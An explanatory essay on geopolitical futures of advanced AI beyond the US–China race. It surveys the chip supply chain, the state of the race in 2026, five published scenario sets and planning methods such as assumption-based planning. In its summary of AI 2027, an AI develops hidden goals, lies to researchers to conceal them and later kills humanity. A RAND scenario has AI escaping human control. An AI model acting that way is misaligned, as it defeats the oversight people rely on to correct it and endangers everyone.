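# Geopolitical futures of advanced AI beyond the US–China race

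## The two-power race as the standard AI scenario

The geopolitics of advanced artificial intelligence concerns which states, companies and alliances will build the most capable AI systems, and what power they will gain or lose as a result. Most detailed stories on the subject describe a two-power race, in which the United States and China compete to build the most capable AI first and nobody else alters the outcome. The race understandably gets most of the attention, because the two countries have most of the chips and the best models. Other futures are possible. The two governments could govern the technology together. Middle powers (states such as Japan or Germany, with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to affect AI's course) could form coalitions. A company could escape every government's control, either superpower could break down politically, or a war over Taiwan could start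 for reasons that have little to do with AI.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier. Compute is the processing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it is the goal in most race scenarios.

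### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a possible future that people describe in order to test plans, whether or not they give it a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date and a probability, and people can later check its accuracy against events. "A Chinese model has a 30% chance of topping this benchmark by June" is a forecast. A story in which a Chinese model does so, and Washington responds by nationalising a laboratory, is a scenario. Forecasts that give a 5% chance to things that happen half the time are poor, but a scenario with a 5% chance can still be worth writing if it helps people find a flaw in their plans, such as a town's evacuation route that crosses the flood plain.

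Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. It therefore makes more sense to assign probabilities to branches than to single stories within them. A branch is a family of scenarios that share one assumption about who acts and with what power.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

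*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, is a prime example. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its own research. China is short of compute, so it sends all the new AI chips it makes or smuggles in to one site, the Centralized Development Zone, which holds about 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one top American laboratory. In 2027 OpenBrain automates coding. China is falling behind on software and steals the weights of OpenBrain's model (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run the model on suitable hardware). The US government then tightens its control over the company. By this point OpenBrain's AI has developed unintended goals, and researchers find that it has lied to them about work that could expose those goals. China is only a few months behind, and company and defence officials must decide whether to stop.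 In one ending, they continue and deploy the AI throughout the government and the armed forces. It oversees a rapid build-up of robots, then kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, Washington merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, and they build a superintelligence that serves a small committee of executives and officials. The committee then makes a deal with China's weaker superintelligence, which humans do not control.

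AI 2027 is a story but also partly a forecast, backed by separate estimates of timelines, of how fast AI would improve once it did the research, and of how well companies could guard their models. Geopolitics drives the accident in the story, because OpenBrain cuts corners on safety when its lead is short, and the theft of its model shortens that lead. AI 2027 concludes that a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal, or the effective surrender of whoever is behind.

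### Four premises

Four premises hold this plot up: capability decides power, a lead compounds, only two states can compete, and each state acts as one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments of people who believe that whoever has the better AI will have power, a position it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, sufficiently advanced AI would bring cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undercut nuclear deterrence, huge coordinated drone swarms, and factories that multiply output. Its owner would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. A milder form of this premise is common in policy writing. For example, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape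 the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. *AI 2027* rejects that assumption in its race ending, where the AI wins. Amadori and colleagues describe a large group of experts who expect AI to replace much human labour without giving any one actor the means to defeat the rest. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Two branches discussed later reject the premise that the lead in AI decides the outcome. Russia and other nuclear-armed states may be able to wreck a rival's lead without a frontier model of their own, and in a Taiwan crisis, geography and armed force could settle matters that the race storyline leaves to AI capability.

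Because AI speeds up AI research, the gap in capability between a leader and a follower can become enormous even if the follower stays only three months behind. In *AI 2027*, research goes 4 times faster once AI can code better than any human, and 250 times faster with a superintelligent AI researcher. A follower three months behind lacks a year's worth of research at the old human pace in the first case, and more than 60 years' worth in the second. Amadori and colleagues report a stronger claim, that the follower never catches up because the best AI also makes the fastest improvements. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

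A lead in AI can compound only if the leader keeps its advances to itself. In *AI 2027* it fails to, because China steals its model. A lead is much harder to keep in scenarios of open and decentralised development. If developers publish their weights, or train models jointly on computers in many countries, the lead disappears before it can compound.

The claim that only two states can compete has the best evidence. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on a database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. But other states can still affect the race. In one branch of scenarios, middle powers pool their resources to build a shared frontier model or to set joint limits. In another, they use their control of chokepoints to bargain. Chokepoints are supply-chain steps controlled by so few suppliers that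 withholding them stops or slows everyone downstream.

The standard scenario also assumes that each state acts as one. Even *AI 2027* relaxes this assumption for the United States, where OpenBrain is in "twin arms races" against China and its domestic competitors. Its China, with one leading company and one central site, is much more centralized than the real one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, treats the possibility that Beijing could pool these companies' chips in an emergency as a serious objection to relying on the American compute advantage, because the United States might be unable to do the same. Three branches reject the assumption that each state acts as one: companies that no single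 government controls, political fragmentation inside the United States, and political fragmentation inside China.

Joint US–China governance fits less neatly, because it is consistent with all four premises but not with the claim that they lead to a race. The two governments could accept the premises and still decline to race, since each would have reason to fear losing everything if it lost.

### How a frontier model comes to exist

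A model begins as a chip design and passes through the hands of several countries before anyone can use it.

1. **Chip design.** Engineers lay out a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. American companies lead, above all Nvidia, along with Google, which designs its own chips with Broadcom. In China the main designer is Huawei. The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.
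2. **Lithography machines.** These use light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. ASML in turn depends on German optics.
3. **Fabrication.** A factory repeats the printing, etching and coating, layer upon layer, until a silicon wafer holds finished chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. China has its own factories, but export controls keep the best machines out of them.
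4. **Memory and packaging.** An AI processor is useless if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers mount stacks of very fast memory beside it. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and Micron in the United States makes much of the rest. Packaging then joins memory and processor into one unit, and for nearly all advanced AI chips this happens in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and fast memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.
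5. **Data centres.** Operators connect tens or hundreds of thousands of chips so that they can work on one job. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports more than 60 very large AI sites in operation or under construction in July 2026, of which China had three.
6. **Power.** The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city. This is a Chinese strength, as China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.
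7. **Training.** Developers run vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its weights after each batch, then refine it with further training on tasks and feedback. The sums involved are hard to picture. *AI 2027* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. By the rough estimates of Epoch AI, the American model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, over a hundred times as many as the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking of the same year.
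8. **Release.** A company can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, as the American leaders do with their best models. Or it can publish open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. Most of the leading Chinese laboratories have done this.

AI development is a two-power race only from about the fifth step of production onward. In the earlier steps, the United States and China both depend on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, although the United States has friendlier relations with all three than China does.

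### The race in late 2026

American companies lead the AI race. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on an index that Raschka (2026) used to compare models over time in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a 3-trillion-parameter model. An American model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

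Three months is at the low end of current estimates of China's lag. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 in July upset Washington's assumption that China was six to 12 months behind. But in November the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, still estimated that American laboratories led by six to nine months.

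Some of this disagreement comes from measurement. Raschka's estimate of the lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The lag also depends on the skill being compared. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trails American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, a skill important to governments. These comparisons all use released models, but laboratories may have had stronger ones in private for months. A lag of three to nine months seems a fair estimate for public models.

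The gap has been about that size for some time. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four. If leads were already compounding, the lag in capability should be growing quickly, but the public record shows little sign of that. This is weak evidence against the premise, though, because the premise concerns a period when AI does most of the research.

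The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in AI models. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips it makes itself. For the first half of 2026, 何 gives the American share of new compute as 78%. China has about 18% of the total number of chips, but many of them are less powerful. Wang puts the overall American advantage at roughly seven to one and Parrack at nine to one.

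Smuggling makes China's compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit) into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit this, with restrictions on use and on particular customers.

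Governments own little of this hardware. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. An American president who wanted to run the race as a single national project would first have to persuade or force these companies to cooperate.

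## Which futures published scenario sets leave out

A scenario set is a group of scenarios that one team publishes together. Governments and think tanks have published a number of them since 2025, and most go well beyond the plot of *AI 2027*. But the sets cover some futures much more fully than others, and a few futures barely appear.

### Degrees of neglect

A scenario set can neglect a branch in four ways:

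- Absent: no scenario mentions the branch.
- Named only: the branch appears in a list of risks or variants, but nothing comes of it.
- Recommended only: the authors urge governments to bring it about, but do not describe a world in which they have done so.
- Plot device: the branch comes true, but only to move another story along. A war in Asia might cut off the supply of chips, for example, and so explain why AI progress slows.

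The alternative to all four is to develop the branch in full, either by making it the main subject of a scenario or by letting its actors make choices that decide the outcome. A planner who reads about the war in Asia as a plot device learns that chips could run short, but not what might start or end the war, or which warning signs to watch for.

### Five recent sets

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes eight futures for American policymakers. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed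 five scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, also has five scenarios, for use across the British government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

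The table shows how these sets treat nine branches that depart from the two-power race. Each cell gives the fullest treatment a branch receives, on a scale that rises from absent through named, recommended and plot device to written. The CFG column is based only on its methodology and scenario overview, and the MIRI column only on the executive summary, so the full texts may treat a branch more fully than the table shows. A dash in either column means only that those parts do not cover the branch.

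| Branch | RAND: Pavel and colleagues | CFG | CIGI: Cass-Beggs and da Mota | UK: Government Office for Science | MIRI: Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US–China governance | Written | Written | Recommended | Named | Recommended |
| Middle powers bargaining with chokepoints | Plot device | – | Absent | Absent | – |
| Middle powers sharing a model or setting joint limits | Named | Named | Recommended | Plot device | – |
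| Companies that no single government controls | Plot device | Written | Written | Absent | – |
| Open and decentralised development | Written | Written | Plot device | Written | Plot device |
| Political fragmentation in the US | Plot device | – | Named | Absent | Named |
| Political fragmentation in China | Named | – | Absent | Absent | – |
| Taiwan crisis with its own causes | Plot device | Plot device | Named | Plot device | – |
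| Other nuclear-armed states as spoilers | Named | – | Named | Absent | – |

This reading covers only five sets, and another reader could reasonably rate some cells one step higher or lower. For instance, in one British scenario two American companies hold nearly the whole AI market, but the cell for independent companies is still marked "absent" because the US government steers both.

Only three of the nine branches have any written entries: open development, joint US–China governance, and companies beyond any government's control. Taiwan is the oddest case because it appears in four columns, but never with a cause outside the AI race. In RAND's version, China threatens the island because it fears falling permanently behind in AI. CFG includes an invasion in its arms race scenario. The British set includes an unexplained conflict in East Asia that restricts the supply of chips. Participants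 at the Ottawa workshop listed annexing Taiwan among the things China might do if it alone had superintelligence.

### RAND's eight futures

RAND's study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the assumptions a plan depends on. They first reviewed academic work. Because there was little theory on the subject, they also reviewed statements by companies, journalists and technologists. Then they drafted scenarios, chosen for their potential impact rather than their probability.

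The team interviewed 26 AI researchers and writers on geopolitics, including former policymakers, and showed them the drafts. It asked which futures seemed most likely, which were most desirable and which were missing. It also asked what would happen if private companies led while the US government struggled to understand the technology, or if the government took over AI development. The team then used the answers and further reading to revise the drafts into eight scenarios.

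The eight come from two axes. One is whether several actors race closely or a single actor leads. The other is who gains.

| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

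The grid has no column for scenarios in which anyone other than the United States or China gains power. If India or the European Union came out ahead of both, the scenario would belong under "both lose power", but no third government ends up stronger in either of the two scenarios RAND puts there. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals, and states struggle to cope. In The AGI Coup, AI systems escape human control and run much of the world for their own benefit.

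Allies matter more in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", where laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. America's allies help keep chips from its adversaries, the European Union aligns its rules with those of the United States, and the United States consolidates its position as global leader. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone, so the scenario fails if the allies split. They do not explore what might cause a split or what the allies could demand in return for their help, though the Dutch or South Korean government would probably start with those questions.

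RAND also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense. The team merged it into the columns for American and adversary gains, because one side usually gains more than the other. That is understandable for comparing the two sides, but it removes one of the most important possibilities for the rest of the world, since a deal between Washington and Beijing might have that result.

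The drafts that interviewees saw sorted futures differently from the final grid, by whether humans managed to govern AGI rather than by who gained from it. In one draft, a single unspecified country or alliance dominated the rest. In another, nonstate actors used AGI to create a "neo-medieval" order of weak states and fragmented societies.

The final version is reasonable because RAND was writing for American policymakers, who need to know what happens to the United States. Pavel and colleagues also state that they did not try to map every future, and that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over. But if another government, such as Canada's or South Korea's, used the grid, its planners would be testing national plans against futures scored by what the United States gains or loses.

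### From hundreds of combinations to five stories

Most of the other teams began with a list of uncertain factors and combined them. The Ottawa organisers used five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three options for the number of leading actors, which makes 30 combinations, and wrote up five. In 2023 the Government Office for Science took five factors with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update added a sixth factor and still has five scenarios. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which could be true or false, then reduced the 512 possible combinations to ten endings.

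Nobody can test a plan against 512 futures, so some cutting is unavoidable. But the way a team cuts affects which branches survive.

The Ottawa organisers asked how many actors would lead in AI, but not which ones. For a single controllable superintelligence, they listed four possible owners: the United States, China, another country or entity, and several governments acting through an international organisation. Participants discussed only the American and Chinese versions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give the other two a line each, although the Canadian government was a co-host and Canada might have a say only in those versions. Some participants discussed what Canada should do if American politics changed and the alliance weakened. Their pragmatic suggestion was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

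The policy advice from Ottawa is more ambitious. It recommends that if the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, other governments lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. This may be a good idea, but no scenario shows governments trying it, so readers cannot see how it might fail. For example, Washington could threaten to cut off chips to any government that signed, or Beijing could join and cheat.

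CFG left out branches for a different reason. It wanted its factors to be as independent of one another as possible, so it removed those it considered "upstream", meaning that they mattered mainly through their effects on other factors. These included a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, a global economic crisis, a public backlash against AI and the 2024 American presidential election. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it also removes many of the shocks that begin outside AI, and a Taiwan crisis or an American political breakdown would probably start with one of those shocks. Two of the nine remaining factors were the size of the American lead over China and the rivalry between the two governments.

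CFG also left out worlds in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It explained that it did not consider these worlds unlikely but thought misuse more relevant to policy. That may be true for a ministry that prepares for attacks, but one deciding whether to build its public services on open models also needs scenarios without large-scale misuse.

The Government Office for Science excludes any policy action by the British government from its scenarios so that officials can add their own policy to each future and see how it performs. As a result, Britain never acts in them. Other middle powers seldom act either, although the rule does not apply to them. The main exception is a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which the European Union and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree on safety standards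 after a series of AI accidents. The agreement mainly serves to explain why AI is fairly safe in 2030, and the scenario does not describe how the allies reached it or who resisted.

Barnett and Scher built their scenarios partly from other people's. Their US National Project, in which Washington races to gain control over AI development worldwide, follows stories by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects, resembles an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. This borrowing favours futures that already have a well-known advocate. None of the four scenarios centres on a European or Indian national project.

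The teams also consulted one another. CFG's list of 20 experts includes two *AI 2027* authors, as well as Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. It was reasonable to consult people who know the subject well, but it means that the five sets are not independent attempts to imagine the future. If all five miss something, that is only weak evidence that it is unimportant.

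### Middle powers mostly rise when AI stalls

In several of these sets, the standing of other countries depends on how fast AI improves. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI runs into technical limits, and the best company in one EU country almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. In the British scenario Open Frontier, progress slows, open models catch up and middle powers depend less on the United States. In the slowest of the Ottawa scenarios, the most advanced AI stops improving, so companies in most countries catch up with it.

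Middle powers matter less in scenarios where AI improves quickly. They lose much of their influence in Take-Off, the British scenario with the fastest AI progress. In the Ottawa scenario where Washington and Beijing each control a superintelligence, government projects in Europe and the Middle East have yet to produce one.

This pattern follows from the premise that a lead in AI compounds. It may be right about who builds the best models, but it is less convincing about bargaining power. Rapid progress would make Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory more valuable, at least until someone found a substitute, so the Netherlands and South Korea might have more leverage in a fast race than in a slow one. RAND's coalition scenario comes closest to this idea, but in that scenario the allies use their leverage on America's behalf.

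### Assigned seats

Role-play games start from a narrower point because their designers decide in advance which roles players can take. In Intelligence Rising, a game about AI futures that its facilitators have studied over 43 sessions, teams represent governments and AI companies. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants act as senior American officials responding to a crisis.

A facilitator can still announce that India has seized a data centre or that Russia has put its nuclear forces on alert, but no player wants India or Russia to succeed. Players with a stake in the outcome look for clever moves, make threats and change their minds, while a country run by the facilitator tends to do whatever the exercise needs. Assigning even one team to play a third country would be a simple way to find out whether that country can change the result.

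### What has been written since 2025

By late 2026, not all of these futures were still rare. Three of the five sets include a full scenario about open development. In CFG's Decentralised Mayhem, a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The British Open Frontier is less violent, but its open models have a home state in practice, because Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

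Joint US–China governance has also received serious attention. In RAND's Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads both countries to sign a treaty that restricts AGI and allows international monitoring of data centres, but both then cheat. CFG devotes a whole scenario, Diplomacy, to joint governance, with endings called Licensed Utopia and Unstable Pause. Outside the five sets, *AI 2040: Plan A* also covers joint governance, and four scenarios from the Carnegie Endowment cover middle powers.

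The most detailed treatment of independent companies comes from Ottawa. In that scenario, five companies have superintelligence, two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. Each is run by a chief executive and a few close colleagues. Governments either leave the companies alone or are effectively controlled by them, and the companies may use national militaries against one another. CFG's ending "Silicon Blackmail" also has a handful of firms that even governments cannot challenge.

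The teams' methods sometimes added branches as well as removing them. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, until reviewers persuaded it to add an ending in which the world stays divided but avoids war. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, CFG gave its Take-off scenario a new ending in which developers are spread more widely around the world.

Political breakdown in either superpower still gets much less coverage. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, unemployment, disinformation and unrest weaken the United States, which helps China pull ahead. China has no comparable trouble in any of the eight futures, though there is a passing reference to its leaders' fear of "faltering regime control". Russia struggles to keep up in RAND's scenarios because it cannot get enough chips. Its nuclear weapons, which do not depend on those chips, play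 no part in them.

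## How to judge the planning value of an unlikely future

Some futures are rightly left out of scenario sets. Planners who prepared for every unlikely future would have no time left for likely problems, so they need a way to tell which unlikely futures are worth the effort.

Planning value is the expected loss that a planner avoids by preparing for a branch, minus the cost of preparing:

planning value = probability × (loss if unprepared − loss if prepared) − cost of preparing

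A branch can be likely or important and still have no planning value. New AI models will almost certainly come out next year, but a ministry that has already budgeted for them has nothing to change. A war between AI-controlled armies would be important, but a town council can do nothing about it and would lose the same amount whether or not it prepared. Vividness is an even worse guide to planning value. A slow tightening of export licences is less dramatic than a robot uprising, but it might justify more preparation.

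The value also depends on who is planning. A South Korean trade ministry and a Californian AI company could agree on the chance of a war over Taiwan and still need to plan for it very differently.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A government buys its AI chips abroad and worries that a crisis will cut off the supply within five years. It puts the probability at 5%. A cut-off would cost the country €100 billion, or €40 billion if it had a reserve of chips. The reserve is a hedge, meaning an action taken now that limits the loss if a branch occurs, and it costs €2 billion. In billions of euros:

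0.05 × (100 − 40) − 2 = 3 − 2 = 1

So the reserve has a planning value of €1 billion. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%, and below that the government should not buy the reserve. Even at 5%, the government will probably spend €2 billion on chips that it never needs.

The government could also wait for a signpost, an observable event that shows a branch becoming more or less likely. Suppose marine insurers stop covering ships on the supply route in 80% of cases where a cut-off is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. The government buys the reserve only if the insurers withdraw.

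- Chance of a correct warning: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04
- Chance of a false alarm: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
- Expected cost of the reserve: (0.04 + 0.095) × 2 = 0.27
- Expected loss avoided: 0.04 × 60 = 2.4
- Planning value: 2.4 − 0.27 = 2.13

Waiting more than doubles the value, even though the government misses one crisis in five and about 70% of the warnings are false alarms. The false alarms are tolerable because the reserve costs much less than the loss it prevents. The break-even probability also falls, from 3.3% to about 0.4%. A good signpost therefore makes much less likely branches worth planning for, as long as watching for it costs little.

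All this assumes the chips arrive in time. If delivery takes a year and the crisis begins a month after the warning, the government pays for the reserve and suffers the full loss anyway, so the planning value falls to −0.27. Waiting for a warning is better than buying at once only if more than about 53% of correct warnings come early enough. The price could also jump after the warning, since other governments would want the same chips.

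### Assumption-based planning

The formula works only once a planner has a branch to put into it. One way to find branches is assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War and later drew on for its eight AGI futures. As Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe it, the method starts from an existing plan instead of a forecast and has five steps:

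1. Find the plan's important assumptions, whose failure would force significant changes to it.
2. Work out which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts that would clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to prevent an assumption from failing (or to make it fail, if the planners would prefer that).
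5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same main title, calls the important assumptions "load-bearing", like the walls that hold up a house. Many things that matter to an organisation are not load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces and spent a lot of money preparing to do so, but it could carry on much as before if it had to fight alone. By contrast, its plan would be in serious trouble if its long-range weapons stopped working against the enemy.

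Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, eight of which its documents never stated. In the sample they published, only the unstated assumptions were arguably important. To find out what might make the assumptions fail, they asked 16 military officers and RAND analysts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant, without anyone having to predict them.

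Signposts are hard to choose. In one of the Army's futures, the United Nations took over America's role as the world's policeman. A single UN peacekeeping mission would not show that this was happening, and Dewar and colleagues doubted that even seven in a row would. They also recommended signposts that an opponent would find hard to fake.

Dewar and colleagues' best example of a hedge comes from the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that sold cheap gas to Europe, and they listed politicians who might lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell worked harder to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.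 The example may not be typical, because it comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell, and a company that guessed wrong would be less likely to appear in such a book.

Dewar and colleagues judge whether an action can wait by asking whether a warning will come, and whether it will come early enough. If no warning will come, they ask whether the organisation could still act fast enough after the assumption had failed. If not, planners should consider acting now. Dewar and colleagues also warn that a hedge can undo a shaping action. Backing away from a wild animal gives a person a head start, but it may provoke an attack that standing still would have prevented. Similarly, a government that stockpiles chips might convince a neighbour that it expects a war.

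A government that plans to rely on American AI models assumes that American companies will keep selling to it, that the US government will let them, and that no war will interrupt the supply of chips to their data centres. It can look for futures in which one of these assumptions fails, which is easier than imagining every possible future.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

Planners often can't agree on whether a branch has a 1% or a 20% chance. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this problem deep uncertainty, meaning that decision makers do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences. Robust decision making, another RAND method, is meant for such cases. Analysts using it compare plans across many possible futures and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them,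 even if it is not the best in any.

A water agency in Southern California had written a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures with different rainfall, costs and success in recycling water. In about 120 of them, the plan failed, meaning its total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. Most of these failures came from the same combination of less rain, less water soaking into the ground and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. RAND then tested a version in which the agency kept the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and responded if it was. This reduced the number of failures to about 30, and some extra recycling and storage at the start reduced it to 25. Most of the improvement came from the regular checks and the responses to them, as in the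 chip reserve example.

In another case, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee saved money across a wide range of assumptions. Congress renewed it. Nobody had to predict how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners, because almost any compensation above zero led to the same answer.

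In both accounts, RAND researchers describe their own method. Both cases also had computer models that could turn assumptions into costs. No comparable model exists for the geopolitics of AI, but planners can still compare a few options by hand. The table does this for the invented chip reserve, with planning values in billions of euros.

| Probability of a cut-off | Do nothing | Buy the reserve now | Wait for the signpost |
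|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −1.4 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | 9.12 |

An official who puts the probability of this future at 1% and one who puts it at 20% will disagree about whether to buy the reserve today. But they could agree to wait and watch the insurers, because waiting is the best option at 1% and 5% and only slightly worse than buying now at 20%.

Current forecasts are not good enough to settle such arguments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and scenarios. (AI models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) It rates trends in compute and investment as strong signals that AI timelines are getting shorter, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI,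 and few outsiders have tested the most influential forecasting models. The review leaves out comparisons of countries' AI capabilities and strategies, so it is little help in estimating the probability of, say, a coalition of middle powers.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of relying on one date. They separate actions that are useful in nearly any future, such as hiring technical experts and learning to evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only if AI develops on a certain schedule. Planners can likewise check whether an action is useful in several branches. Suppose three mutually exclusive branches each have a 2% chance of cutting off the chips. None would justify the reserve alone, but their combined chance is 6%, which gives the reserve a planning value of 0.06 × 60 − 2 = 1.6.

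They are cautious about automatic responses to signposts and favour regular reassessment over fixed commitments. AI systems have already passed professional exams and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. Regular reassessment seems right for large and irreversible decisions, but a government that reassesses for six months after every warning loses most of the warning's benefit. For a cheap hedge, it makes more sense to agree in advance on who will buy it and when.

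### Detailed stories seem more probable

Scenarios can distort the judgement of the planners who use them. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together.

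These estimates cannot both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Students made the same mistake when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

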